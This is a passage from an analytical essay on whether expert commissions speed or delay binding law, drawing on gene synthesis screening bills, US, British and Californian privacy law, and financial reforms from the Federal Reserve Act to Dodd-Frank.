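In 2021 Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which included members of Congress and outside experts. In its April 2025 report, the commission focused mostly on competition with China and asked for at least $15 billion in federal spending over five years and simpler regulation of familiar products. According to Senator Tom Cotton's office, the commission later endorsed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Cotton, a Republican, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January 2026. The bill would have the Secretary of Commerce issue binding rules on gene synthesis.

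| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Select Agent regulations | In force | Anyone in the US who holds the listed germs and toxins |
| Policy on high-risk research, July 2026 | Agencies are phasing it in | Researchers and institutions with federal life sciences funding |
| Gene synthesis policy, November 2026 | Full force in October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
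| Senate and House gene synthesis bills | Pending | Would bind suppliers whoever their customers are |
| Report of the biotechnology commission, April 2025 | Advice | Nobody |

Unlike the geneticists of 1977, much of the regulated industry wants the law. Large DNA manufacturers have endorsed legislation because companies that screen their orders now compete with others that don't pay for screening. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) also lists support from both parties among the bill's advantages, but warns that Congress may be gridlocked and that industry may gain too much influence over the rules. If Congress does not pass a bill before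 its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

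## Online privacy: repeated studies and reliance on self-regulation

American internet companies offered voluntary privacy controls in the 1990s partly to keep Congress from passing a statute, whereas British embryologists had run voluntary controls while waiting for a statute they wanted. By then experts had been advising the federal government on personal data for more than twenty years. Their core advice, that people should know who holds information about them and have some say in how it is used, had hardly changed. Congress applied that advice to federal agencies in 1974 and to children's websites in 1998, but as of December 2026 it has not applied it to business in general. Because the advice changed so little, the different outcomes probably depended on the circumstances in which each report arrived.

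### The 1973 committee and the Privacy Act

In 1972 Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), appointed an advisory committee to study computer records about people. Its report, HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, came out in July 1973. Most of the members had not thought the problem urgent at first, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. They proposed five principles, now known as fair information practices:

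- No organisation should keep a system of personal records in secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it.
- An organisation that obtains information for one purpose must not use it for another without the person's consent.
- People must be able to correct their records.
- Organisations must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

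The committee wanted Congress to apply these principles to every automated system of personal data, including those of private companies, with criminal penalties and civil remedies for violations. President Ford signed the Privacy Act on 31 December 1974, 17 months after the report, but the Act bound only federal agencies. The *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* counts the committee among the more significant influences on the Act.

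The urgency came from Watergate, the scandal that had led President Nixon to resign that August. It included illegal wiretaps and attempts by his aides to use tax records against his opponents, and few members of Congress wanted to defend unrestricted government files that autumn. Congressional committees had also been holding hearings on government data banks for years, so the HEW committee probably shaped a law that was already likely.

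Companies had no scandal comparable to Watergate. Senator Sam Ervin, who had led the Senate's Watergate investigation, introduced a bill in May 1974 that covered private business and created a permanent privacy board. Congress dropped both provisions and set up a temporary Privacy Protection Study Commission to examine the private sector. A study took the place of a rule, but a binding rule was already unlikely because a committee had removed business coverage from the bill.

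### The 1977 commission's proposals for business

The new commission, led by the accountant David Linowes, reported in July 1977 with 162 recommendations on the records kept by banks, insurers, employers, hospitals and others. It favoured separate rules for each industry over a single code, and for employers it relied mostly on voluntary action.

Congress enacted little of this. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 limited federal officials' access to bank records, but it again restrained the government more than business. Congress was also responding to a 1976 Supreme Court ruling that customers had no constitutional protection for those records. President Carter proposed further laws in 1979, and the House rejected a bill on medical records the next year.

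The commission had good reason to treat industries separately, since a hospital and a mail-order company use personal information differently. But this meant supporters needed a separate bill for each industry, and each bill had to get past the industry that knew most about its subject. No deadline or scandal made Congress take up the bills together.

### How self-regulation was supposed to work

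The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, began holding workshops on internet privacy in 1995. Although it is a standing regulator, its position on this subject was much like that of an expert commission. It could sue companies for deceiving customers, but the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) acknowledged that it generally had no authority to require websites to adopt privacy policies or follow fair information practices.

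Self-regulation was meant to substitute for binding rules. Trade associations wrote guidelines, and websites posted policies describing what they did with personal data. A site could also join a seal programme such as TRUSTe, which required its members to follow certain practices and monitored their compliance. If a site broke a promise in its policy, the FTC could take it to court.

This arrangement gave companies a perverse incentive not to promise privacy, because those that did faced more legal risk from the FTC than those that promised nothing. FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky nevertheless preferred self-regulation to detailed legislation because the technology was changing so quickly. The NIH's director had given the same reason for preferring guidelines on recombinant DNA.

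### The children's privacy law of 1998

In March 1998 FTC staff visited over 1,400 commercial websites. In the agency's June report, Landesberg, Levin and colleagues found that 92% of sites in a random sample collected personal information, but only 14% gave any notice of their information practices and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy.

Of the 212 children's sites in the survey, 89% collected personal information from children. One site asked children whether they had received stocks or savings bonds as gifts and whether their parents owned mutual funds. Only 1% of the sites obtained a parent's permission first, according to Pitofsky's July testimony to Congress, *Consumer Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998).

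The FTC asked for a law to protect children and put off its advice on everyone else. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in October, four months after the FTC's report (Pitofsky, 1999). The law requires sites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. The FTC's detailed regulations took effect in April 2000.

Children got a privacy law and adults did not, even though children's sites were more likely to disclose something about their practices (54%) than sites in the general sample (14%). Nobody could argue that a ten-year-old who disliked a privacy policy should shop elsewhere. Police also feared that predators would find children through chat rooms, and parents were a large constituency that few politicians would oppose. The sponsors attached the measure to a huge spending bill that Congress had to pass to fund the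 government, so it did not need separate floor time.

The law also gave companies some protection by letting them follow industry guidelines that the FTC had approved, a form of self-regulation backed by legal standards. Small firms still found compliance expensive. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* cited press reports in 2000 that some had stopped serving children, and one lawyer's estimate that compliance would cost her clients between $60,000 and $100,000 a year.

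### The general law that the FTC asked for in 2000

In July 1998, Pitofsky testified that new government authority would be necessary unless industry could show "broad-based and effective" self-regulation by the end of the year. He gave Congress a model statute that would set basic standards, have an agency write detailed rules, and provide a safe harbour for companies that followed approved guidelines. A month earlier, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights*, Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired the House subcommittee on consumer protection, had warned companies to write voluntary guidelines or risk having Congress do it for them.

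The deadline passed without a law. In 1999 a Georgetown University professor, Mary Culnan, surveyed a sample of busy sites and found far more notices than the FTC had found the year before. A majority of the FTC's commissioners decided to give industry more time. In early 2000 the agency ran another survey of its own, with these results alongside the earlier ones:

| Share of sites in the random sample | 1998 (FTC) | 1999 (Georgetown) | 2000 (FTC) |
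|---|---|---|---|
| Posted any privacy disclosure | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Posted a privacy policy | 2% | 44% | 62% |
| Addressed notice, choice, access and security, at least in part | Not available | 10% | 20% |
| Displayed a privacy seal | Not available | Not available | 8% |

The table's rise from 14% in 1998 to 66% in 1999 overstates the progress, because Culnan sampled heavily visited sites, while the FTC had sampled more widely in 1998. Even so, posting a notice had clearly become normal practice.

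The content of the notices had improved much less. A notice that read "This is a secure order form" counted as a disclosure. The FTC looked for four practices: telling people what a site collects and how it uses the information (notice), letting them refuse further uses (choice), letting them see or correct their data (access), and protecting the data (security). Among sites that collected identifying information, 41% met the standard for notice and choice, and 20% met all four at least partly. The 8% with a seal were the only sites in the sample shown to have accepted outside monitoring.

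Self-regulation had not become broad-based, so it failed Pitofsky's own test. In May 2000 the commissioners voted three to two to issue a report recommending that Congress pass a general law.

#### The dissent

Orson Swindle, one of the dissenters, called the report "embarrassingly flawed". He made several good points:

- The survey measured what sites said about access and security, so it could not show how they actually treated personal data.
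- The 10% and 20% in the table came from different questions. On the closest comparison available, he calculated, the 2000 figure was 25%.
- Large sites did better, and they had most of the traffic. Of the most popular sites, 42% covered all four practices and 45% had a seal.
- The majority had not estimated what a law would cost.

His 25% figure is the best argument for waiting. If the share had kept rising by 15 percentage points a year, it would have passed half in 2002. But the companies slowest to adopt a voluntary standard tend to be those with the least reason to do so. All the measured progress also came while the FTC was openly considering a request for legislation, so it is poor evidence of what companies would have done without that threat.

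The majority did not produce an estimate to answer the objection about cost. It also paid little attention to the FTC's own expert panel. The FTC had convened 40 business representatives, security specialists and privacy advocates to advise on access and security. They reported on 15 May 2000, a week before the FTC published its report. They could not agree on a definition of reasonable access, so they offered four. The majority treated these as options for an agency to choose between after Congress had passed a law, while Swindle saw the disagreement as a reason not to pass one yet.

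#### The next chairman drops the request

George W. Bush became president in January 2001, and his choice for FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, withdrew the request that October. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) said, "At this time, we need more law enforcement, not more laws." He said it was "too soon" to know whether anyone could write a workable law, pointing to the unreadable privacy notices that banks had just sent out under a 1999 financial law and to the advisory panel's disagreements. He also argued that a law limited to the internet made little sense when companies collected more data offline.

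FTC chairman Muris planned to enforce companies' privacy promises more vigorously, which would increase the risk for companies that made them and leave the rest alone. Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked* reported that privacy groups and some of his fellow commissioners thought this would penalise the companies that had already adopted good practices.

In 2002 the Senate's commerce committee approved a general bill from its chairman, Ernest Hollings, but the full Senate never voted on it. Waiting for self-regulation may have lost supporters their best chance to pass a general law. In 1998 the FTC had a model statute, and Congress was willing to legislate on children. When the FTC asked for a general law in 2000, a presidential election was less than six months away, and the agency's next chairman disagreed with the request. Industry would have fought a general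 law in 1998 too, so the two-year delay probably reduced its chances without being the only reason it failed.

Muris had more success where he could write a rule himself. In the same speech he proposed a national list of people who did not want telemarketing calls, using the FTC's existing power over telephone sales. The list opened in June 2003, and Americans registered some 50 million numbers within three months. When a court ruled that September that the FTC lacked the authority to run it, Congress voted within days to confirm that authority. Tens of millions of voters would have noticed if the list had ended, a pressure that Congress never faced over the general privacy bill.

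#### The 2012 report

In March 2012, the FTC's commissioners voted three to one for a report that again urged Congress to consider a baseline privacy law. The agency also encouraged another voluntary measure, a browser setting called Do Not Track that would tell websites not to follow users from site to site. Companies and privacy advocates could not agree on how sites had to respond to the signal. The group writing the technical standard disbanded in 2019, and most sites ignored the setting. Congress did not pass a general privacy law.

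### Britain: two reports and a treaty

In January 1970 the Labour MP Brian Walden asked the House of Commons to pass a bill creating a general right of privacy. The government promised a committee of inquiry, Britain's first on privacy, and Walden withdrew his bill in response. Ministers limited the committee, chaired by Kenneth Younger, to the private sector. It reported in July 1972, rejected a general right of privacy and proposed ten principles that computer users should follow voluntarily.

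In 1975 the government accepted that computer records needed a law, but it appointed a second committee, chaired by Sir Norman Lindop, to work out the details. The committee reported in December 1978 and recommended an independent authority that would write legally binding codes for different kinds of data user. Five months later Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives, who had little enthusiasm for new regulators, won a general election.

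The pressure to act came from abroad. In January 1981 the Council of Europe opened a data protection convention for signature. Countries that joined had to have a data protection law and could block transfers of personal data to countries without equivalent protection. British banks, insurers and computer firms stood to lose business if Britain stayed out. The government signed the convention that May, published its proposals in 1982, and passed the Data Protection Act in July 1984, twelve years after Younger's report and more than five after Lindop's.

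The Act was much weaker than Lindop's design. Organisations had to register with a Data Protection Registrar and follow general principles close to the convention's, but the codes of practice had no legal force. The committees had done the preparatory work, and the convention largely determined the date and minimum content of the law.

Similar pressure later reached the United States but did not produce a statute. A European Union directive that took effect in October 1998 restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. In 2000 American and European officials agreed on the Safe Harbor scheme, under which American companies could promise to follow European-style principles and the FTC would pursue those that broke the promise. The scheme removed the threat to trade without a new law until the EU's highest court struck it down in 2015. Officials then negotiated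 two more schemes of the same kind, one after the other.

### California: a law in a week

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million on a ballot measure that would have given Californians new rights over their personal data. He collected more than 600,000 signatures, enough to put it to the voters in November 2018. Large technology and telecoms companies gave money to defeat it. In March 2018, news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The news made the measure more likely to pass.

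Both sides had reason to bargain. Companies disliked the measure's provisions on lawsuits, and state legislators find it hard to amend a law that voters have passed. Mactaggart faced an expensive campaign. A 2014 reform allowed him to withdraw the measure until 28 June, so he offered to do so if the legislature first passed an acceptable law.

Legislators put the deal into an existing bill about a week before the deadline. Both chambers passed it unanimously on 28 June, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day. The California Consumer Privacy Act gave people the right to learn what a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Most of these rights were close to the 1973 principles, so legislators could write the law without another study.

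The law was passed quickly and contained drafting errors that the legislature had to correct within three months. The legislature kept amending it the following year. Mactaggart thought the amendments might weaken the law, so in 2020 he put a stronger version on the ballot that also created a dedicated enforcement agency, and voters approved it. A commission might have caught the errors, but it would also have given companies a reason to ask for a delay, which the ballot deadline did not allow.

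### What delay would have cost

| Measure | Report before it | Time from report to law | Cost of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Privacy Act, 1974 | HEW committee, 1973 | 17 months | Legislators would have seemed to tolerate abuses like Watergate |
| US children's privacy law, 1998 | FTC, 1998 | 4 months | Legislators would have had to explain themselves to parents |
| British Data Protection Act, 1984 | Younger, 1972, and Lindop, 1978 | 12 years and 5½ years | Other countries could have blocked data transfers to British firms |
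| California privacy law, 2018 | None | No report | Voters might have passed a stricter measure that was hard to amend |
| General US privacy law | FTC, 2000 and 2012 | No law by December 2026 | Little for the companies that opposed it |

In each successful case, delay would have hurt people who could otherwise have blocked the law or ignored the issue. Delay past Pitofsky's 1998 deadline would not have hurt them. When the deadline expired, the FTC could only ask Congress for a law, and the commissioners could extend the deadline, which they did.

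Another explanation for the pattern is the strength of the opposition. Three of the four laws faced little: federal agencies could not lobby as freely as companies, few firms would defend collecting data from children, and the British Act required little of business. The general American law would have imposed costs on thousands of companies. But California shows that a deadline can overcome strong opposition, since many of the companies that would have fought a federal law accepted a state one within a week. This is only one case, and there is no federal equivalent of a state ballot measure.

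### Congress in 2026

State privacy laws have given American companies a reason to want a federal law. Supporters of the SECURE Data Act, a House Republican bill, told a June 2026 hearing that 22 states had privacy statutes and that small firms struggled with the differences, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The bill would set one national standard, which opponents argued would be weak and favour companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*.

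The dispute is largely about preemption, or whether a federal law should override state laws, which also divided Congress over recombinant DNA. In 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but California's leaders objected that it would override their state's law, and the bill never reached the floor. A successor stalled in 2024. Companies want a federal law mainly because it would replace the state laws. People who prefer the stronger state laws now lose nothing by waiting, so they have no reason to compromise.

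Children's privacy again looks easier to legislate. In June 2026, senior House members from both parties agreed on a children's internet safety bill that included provisions on privacy and data brokers, companies that trade in personal information (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill*, 2026).

Like the gene synthesis bills, both bills will lapse if they are still pending when this Congress ends, and little time remains. Republicans lost both chambers in November, and Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* that the House majority had to cancel a planned vote because 14 of its members did not turn up. In the next Congress, Democrats will control both committees that handle privacy, and they have generally been less willing to override state laws.

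## Financial crises: whether the law waits for the report

Most of the reports on online privacy reached Congress when its members lost little by ignoring them. In a financial crisis, delay hurts lawmakers politically right away, because voters have lost jobs or savings and their taxes are rescuing banks, but the anger usually fades within a few years. Lawmakers who wait for an expert report may understand the problem better but then lack the votes to act on it. Tama found that commissions have more influence after a crisis, but he studied only national security panels, so his finding does not show whether lawmakers risk more by acting before the report or by waiting for it.

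| Subject | Crisis | Expert report | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US central bank | Panic of 1907 | January 1912 | December 1913 |
| Structure of British banks | Bank rescues of 2008 | September 2011 | December 2013 |
| Structure of EU banks | Bank rescues from 2008 | October 2012 | None |
| US derivatives | Near-collapse of a hedge fund, September 1998 | November 1999 | December 2000, removing most regulation |
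| US financial system | Crash of 2008 | January 2011 | July 2010 |

### The Federal Reserve Act and the plan it replaced

In October 1907 depositors rushed to withdraw their money from several New York financial firms. The United States had no central bank to lend to them, so the banker J. P. Morgan organised a private rescue. Congress responded in May 1908 with a temporary law that let banks issue emergency currency. The law also created the National Monetary Commission to work out a permanent reform. Its 18 members all came from Congress, so it was partly a legislative committee, but it was temporary, gathered evidence in European capitals and had no power to make rules.

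The chairman, Senator Nelson Aldrich, worked out much of the plan with bankers at a secret meeting on Jekyll Island, Georgia, in November 1910. The bankers told others they were going duck hunting, according to Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Act Signed into Law*. The commission sent Congress its plan for a National Reserve Association in 1912. Only six of the association's 46 board members would have come from the government, and its head would have come from a list of three names that the association supplied.

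Democrats campaigned against the plan that year and won the presidency and both chambers. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Born of a Panic*, Aldrich's name had badly hurt the plan because people in the South and West associated him with the wealthy families of the East. Representative Carter Glass drafted a new bill with the help of Henry Parker Willis, a professor who also wrote for a business newspaper. President Wilson signed the Federal Reserve Act on 23 December 1913.

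The Act departed from the commission's plan on who would be in control. It provided for eight to twelve regional banks instead of a single association, and a supervising board made up entirely of presidential appointees. Glass had wanted bankers to keep most of the authority, but Wilson insisted on a government board.

Even so, the law that passed resembled the commission's defeated plan. The Cato Institute's *New York's Bank*, which is critical of the Federal Reserve, describes the commission as a front for Aldrich's own agenda, yet credits the commission's publicity campaign with forcing the Democrats to adopt similar provisions. Both plans let banks pool their reserves and exchange short-term business loans for cash. The commission therefore probably affected the law's contents more than its date.

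Six years passed between the panic and the Act, but the temporary law let banks issue emergency currency in the meantime. When war broke out in Europe in August 1914, the new regional banks had not yet opened, and American banks met the demand for cash by issuing nearly $400 million of this currency. Congress had time for a long study because it had dealt with the most urgent danger first.

### Splitting up banks in Britain and the European Union

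Britain also passed its urgent law first. After the government rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland and other lenders in 2008, the Banking Act 2009 gave the authorities permanent powers to take over a failing bank. The Act left open whether banks that held ordinary people's savings should also run investment banks. The Liberal Democrats wanted to separate the two businesses and many Conservatives did not. When the parties formed a coalition in May 2010, they agreed to refer the question to a commission.

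Chancellor George Osborne announced the Independent Commission on Banking, chaired by the economist Sir John Vickers, on 16 June 2010. It was due to report by the end of September 2011, according to Mondo Visione's *Final Report of the UK Independent Commission on Banking* (2011), and did so on 12 September. The commission recommended a "ring-fence" rather than a full break-up of large banks. A large bank would have to put its household and small-business accounts into a separate company with its own board and capital, so that those services could continue if the investment bank failed. Shearman & Sterling's *The Vickers Report and the UK Government's Response* (2012) adds that the commission wanted higher capital requirements, priority for insured deposits when a bank fails, and more competition.

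Osborne told the House of Commons on the day of the report that "we will legislate in this Parliament" (Parallel Parliament, *Independent Banking Commission Report Debate*, 2011). The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act became law on 18 December 2013, 27 months after the report. Ministers followed the commission on the ring-fence but not on all its recommendations. For example, Vickers wanted the largest retail banks to hold capital worth about 4% of their total assets, but the government kept to the international figure of 3%.

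A scandal during the wait made the law tougher. In the summer of 2012, regulators revealed that traders at Barclays had tried to manipulate LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts around the world. Parliament set up its own Commission on Banking Standards, which examined the draft bill and persuaded the government to let regulators split up a bank that tried to get around its ring-fence. The bill drew heavily on the work of both commissions, according to the House of Commons Library (2013). Without the scandal, banks might have used those months to weaken the bill.

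The Vickers commission probably made the ring-fencing law possible, because the coalition partners disagreed and no bill to separate the banks was close to passing in 2010. It also set a slow timetable, proposing that banks comply by the start of 2019. CISI's *Will ring-fencing make UK banks safer* confirms that the ring-fence took effect on 1 January that year, more than a decade after the rescues. The ring-fence covered banks with more than £25 billion in retail deposits, a threshold the government raised to £35 billion in 2025.

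When the Act passed, Vickers said in a government announcement, *Banking Reform Act becomes law*, that the rest of Europe still needed safer bank structures. The European Union had appointed its own expert group in February 2012 under Erkki Liikanen, the governor of Finland's central bank. The group reported that October and recommended that banks with large trading businesses move them into separate companies and leave deposits in the original bank. This was nearly the reverse of the British design but had the same purpose.

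The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, did not propose a law until January 2014, nearly 16 months after the report. Unlike Liikanen's plan, the proposal would have banned about 30 of the largest banks from trading for their own profit and let supervisors decide whether to separate other trading. Voters elected a new European Parliament that May, before the old one had dealt with the bill. A parliamentary committee narrowly rejected an amended text in May 2015. National governments agreed on their own version the next month, but they and Parliament never negotiated a final law. In October 2017 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

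The Commission argued that other reforms had by then achieved the main aim, which was at least partly true. The EU had adopted stricter capital rules and a law on winding up failing banks, and had put the largest euro area banks under the supervision of the European Central Bank. These reforms were binding, so voluntary guidelines did not take the place of a law here. France and Germany had also passed milder separation laws in 2013 and had little reason to want a stricter European one.

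The Liikanen group finished in eight months, about half the time Vickers took, so a slow inquiry does not explain the result. Osborne had a parliamentary majority and a public promise to keep. The European Commission needed both the Parliament and the national governments to agree, and the sense of emergency had passed by the time they considered the bill.

### The study that kept derivatives unregulated

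A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat or an interest rate. In a swap, for example, a company worried about rising interest rates pays a bank a fixed rate and receives a variable one. In 1974 Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a standing regulator, and required most derivatives to trade on exchanges that the CFTC supervised.

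Banks nevertheless built a huge private market in swaps during the 1980s. It was unclear whether these contracts were legal. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling 2003) explains that the CFTC exempted swaps in 1993 on several conditions, including that the parties negotiate the terms individually. By the end of the 1990s many swaps had become standardised. A court could rule that such a swap was an illegal futures contract and void it, and the losing side would then not have to pay.

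In May 1998 the CFTC, under its chairwoman Brooksley Born, asked the public whether the exemptions still made sense. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) invited comments on whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records and report their trades. The CFTC said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and that the document did not change the legal status of any contract.

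The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, objected the same day. Their joint statement expressed "grave concerns" and offered to pursue legislation (U.S. Treasury, 1998). They feared that asking whether swaps needed regulation would suggest that existing ones might be illegal. The risk was real, but Congress could have removed it by declaring existing contracts valid while still letting the CFTC consider rules for future ones.

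The Treasury instead proposed to bar the CFTC from acting on the document while officials carried out a study. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Born (1998) warned that such a bill would prevent the agency from dealing with market emergencies. InvestmentNews reported that the CFTC then voted unanimously for a temporary halt until Congress reconvened.

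In September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with less than $5 billion of its own money, came close to defaulting on derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue by 14 financial firms. A few weeks later Congress passed the freeze anyway, as part of a large spending law. The freeze lasted until the end of March 1999.

#### Who did the study

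The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, conducted the study. Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee, later said he and his House counterpart had requested it because of the financial turmoil of 1998 and signs that the CFTC might regulate the market on its own.

Three of the group's four members led agencies that had publicly opposed the CFTC's inquiry before the study began. Born, the fourth member, left office in June 1999, and her successor, William Rainer, signed the group's report to Congress that November. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the four members unanimously recommended excluding most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from the CFTC's governing law. They left open whether some of these markets might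 need regulation later.

Congress enacted the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000, 13 months after the report, as part of another large spending law. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* (Jickling 2003) finds that the act generally followed the group's recommendations. Earlier reform attempts had stalled because the regulators disagreed, so their unanimous report removed a major obstacle. The report thus enabled a binding law, though one that took power away from a regulator.

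Congress went further than the experts on energy and metals. The working group had wanted to keep contracts on commodities with limited supplies, such as oil, under the existing law because traders could more easily manipulate their prices. The Act let large firms trade energy and metals contracts privately, subject to little more than rules against fraud and manipulation. Enron, the energy trading company that collapsed a year later, had lobbied for this change.

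The same working group had also published a report on Long-Term Capital Management in April 1999, which recommended that hedge funds disclose more about their risks. Congress did not pass a law to require this. It did adopt the recommendations that the financial industry wanted, from the group's other report, published within seven months of the first.

#### What the freeze prevented

The private derivatives market grew more than sevenfold, to a face value of $672.6 trillion in June 2008. This figure exaggerates the money at risk, because parties use face value only to calculate payments. In its 1998 document, the CFTC estimated market value at about 3% of face value, a ratio that would still put the 2008 market at roughly $20 trillion. The insurer American International Group had sold $79 billion of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a debt such as a mortgage security goes bad,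 without setting aside money to cover them. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescue it.

Born (2011), in *Deregulation*, recounts that the official inquiry into the crash called the 2000 law "a key turning point" on the way to the crisis. She was a member of that inquiry and had lost the original argument, so she was hardly neutral, but the market figures do not depend on her opinion.

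It is much less certain that the 1998 freeze stopped a rule. The CFTC had only asked questions, its commissioners had voted to pause, and every other major financial regulator opposed it. Credit default swaps were also still new, and a rule written in 1999 might not have covered them. The freeze lasted less than six months, whereas the 2000 law took away the CFTC's power for ten years. A later CFTC chairman who saw the market growing could not have reopened the question without a new Act of Congress.

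The 2000 law did allow the industry to reduce its own risks by permitting clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and cover the loss if one side fails. Jickling found that two years later they had not replaced private dealing to any major degree. In 2010 Congress made clearing compulsory for certain swaps and required major dealers to register, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2015).

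### Dodd-Frank and the inquiry that came too late

The 2010 law was the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the crash of 2008. Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009 to investigate the crash, but did not wait for its report. The Treasury published its reform plan in June 2009, before congressional leaders had chosen the commission's chairman, Phil Angelides. The House passed its bill in December, a month before the commission's first major hearing. President Obama signed the Act on 21 July 2010, six months before the commission reported on 27 January 2011.

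Congress asked the commission to examine the domestic and global causes of the crisis, but not to recommend policy. Its statute listed 22 topics, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report*, and the commission could demand documents and testimony. Democratic leaders chose six members and Republican leaders four.

*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and the Politics of Governmental Investigations* (Perino, 2012) concludes that the commission had no discernible influence on Dodd-Frank. Perino compares it with the Senate investigation that Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, led from 1933. Pecora questioned the country's leading bankers in public while Congress was writing new laws. James Landis, who helped draft the securities laws, acknowledged that "we built completely on his work". Pecora's hearings influenced the laws because Congress did not have to wait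 for his report, which he did not write until June 1934, days after Congress had created the SEC.

The 2009 inquiry could have worked the same way. Senator Christopher Dodd, one of the Act's two main sponsors, suggested that the commission pass evidence to congressional committees as it found it, but Perino found no sign that it did. The commission's members also disagreed about whether their job was to explain the crisis, build support for reform or hold bankers responsible. In July 2010, while Congress was completing the bill that would regulate derivatives, the CFTC's new chairman was still telling the commission about their history.

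#### The argument for waiting

Peter Wallison, one of the Republican appointees, argued at the commission's first public meeting that Congress should know the central causes of the crisis before it passed a law to prevent another. This principle is sensible, because legislators who misjudged the causes could impose heavy costs on the wrong activities and leave the real danger unaddressed.

But the commission's deadline was 15 December 2010, six weeks after midterm elections in which Republicans won the House and Democrats lost seats in the Senate. Nearly all House Republicans had voted against Dodd-Frank, and the final bill had received exactly the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. If Congress had waited for the report, it would probably have passed a much narrower law or none.

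The report would not have settled the causes either, because the commission's ten members produced three different accounts. The six Democratic appointees concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed, among other things, widespread failures of regulation. Three Republicans rejected "as too simplistic the hypothesis that too little regulation caused the crisis", RTTNews reported. Wallison dissented alone and blamed the government's housing policy. Perino points out that investigators can find the part that destroyed a space shuttle, while economists are still debating what caused the Great Depression. If Congress had waited for agreement about the causes, it could have waited indefinitely.

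The commission did leave evidence. It interviewed more than 700 witnesses and reviewed millions of pages of documents, and in 2016 the National Archives opened many of the commission's records to the public (National Archives, 2016). These showed that the commission had sent the Justice Department 11 referrals concerning possible crimes by nine people and 14 companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a prominent critic of Wall Street, complained in a letter that the department had not criminally prosecuted any of them, though she noted that five of the companies had paid to settle with it (Warren, 2016). A referral shows only that the commission found something worth investigating, but this part of its work also ended with little enforcement.

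### The studies that Dodd-Frank ordered

Congress left many questions open by legislating first, and it dealt with some of them by requiring studies in the Dodd-Frank Act. When the Act passed, the law firm Davis Polk counted 67 one-time studies and 243 new rules for regulators to write. Most of the studies were not tied to a rule, but Congress made several a condition for a rule or a step towards one.

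| Study | What the Act said about a rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| How to apply the "Volcker rule", a ban on banks trading for their own profit (January 2011) | Regulators had to write one within nine months of the study | Final rule in December 2013 |
| Duties of brokers who advise ordinary investors (January 2011) | The SEC could write one | A different rule from the one its staff recommended, in 2019 |
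| Conflicts of interest at credit rating agencies (December 2012) | The SEC had to write one if it thought this necessary or appropriate | No rule |
| Contract clauses that send customers' disputes to private arbitration (March 2015) | The consumer finance regulator could restrict them only after the study | Rule in July 2017, which Congress cancelled that autumn |

The researchers finished the first two studies on time, within six months. Most of the delay came afterwards, when regulators had to decide what to do with the findings. The Volcker rule was more than two years late because five agencies had to agree on how to distinguish banned trading from permitted trading. They still finished it because the Act required them to.

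The SEC had more freedom in regulating brokers. Its staff recommended that brokers meet the same standard as investment advisers, who must put a client's interests first. Two of the five commissioners objected that the staff had not shown that the existing rules harmed investors. The SEC adopted no rule for eight years, then set a separate standard for brokers that many consumer groups considered too weak.

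The arbitration study is the clearest example of how a required study can cause a regulator to lose its rule. Many banks' contracts barred customers from suing as a group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank had created, spent about three years on the study and found that few customers brought arbitration cases on their own. In May 2016 it proposed a rule letting customers join group lawsuits, and it published the final rule in July 2017. By then Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. They cancelled the rule through the faster procedure for overturning agency rules, with Vice President Pence breaking a 50–50 tie in the Senate.

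If the Bureau had issued the same rule by 2014, President Obama could have vetoed any attempt to cancel it. The study gave the rule a much stronger factual basis, which would have helped in court, but it did not change how senators voted.

### The court decision on shareholder nominations

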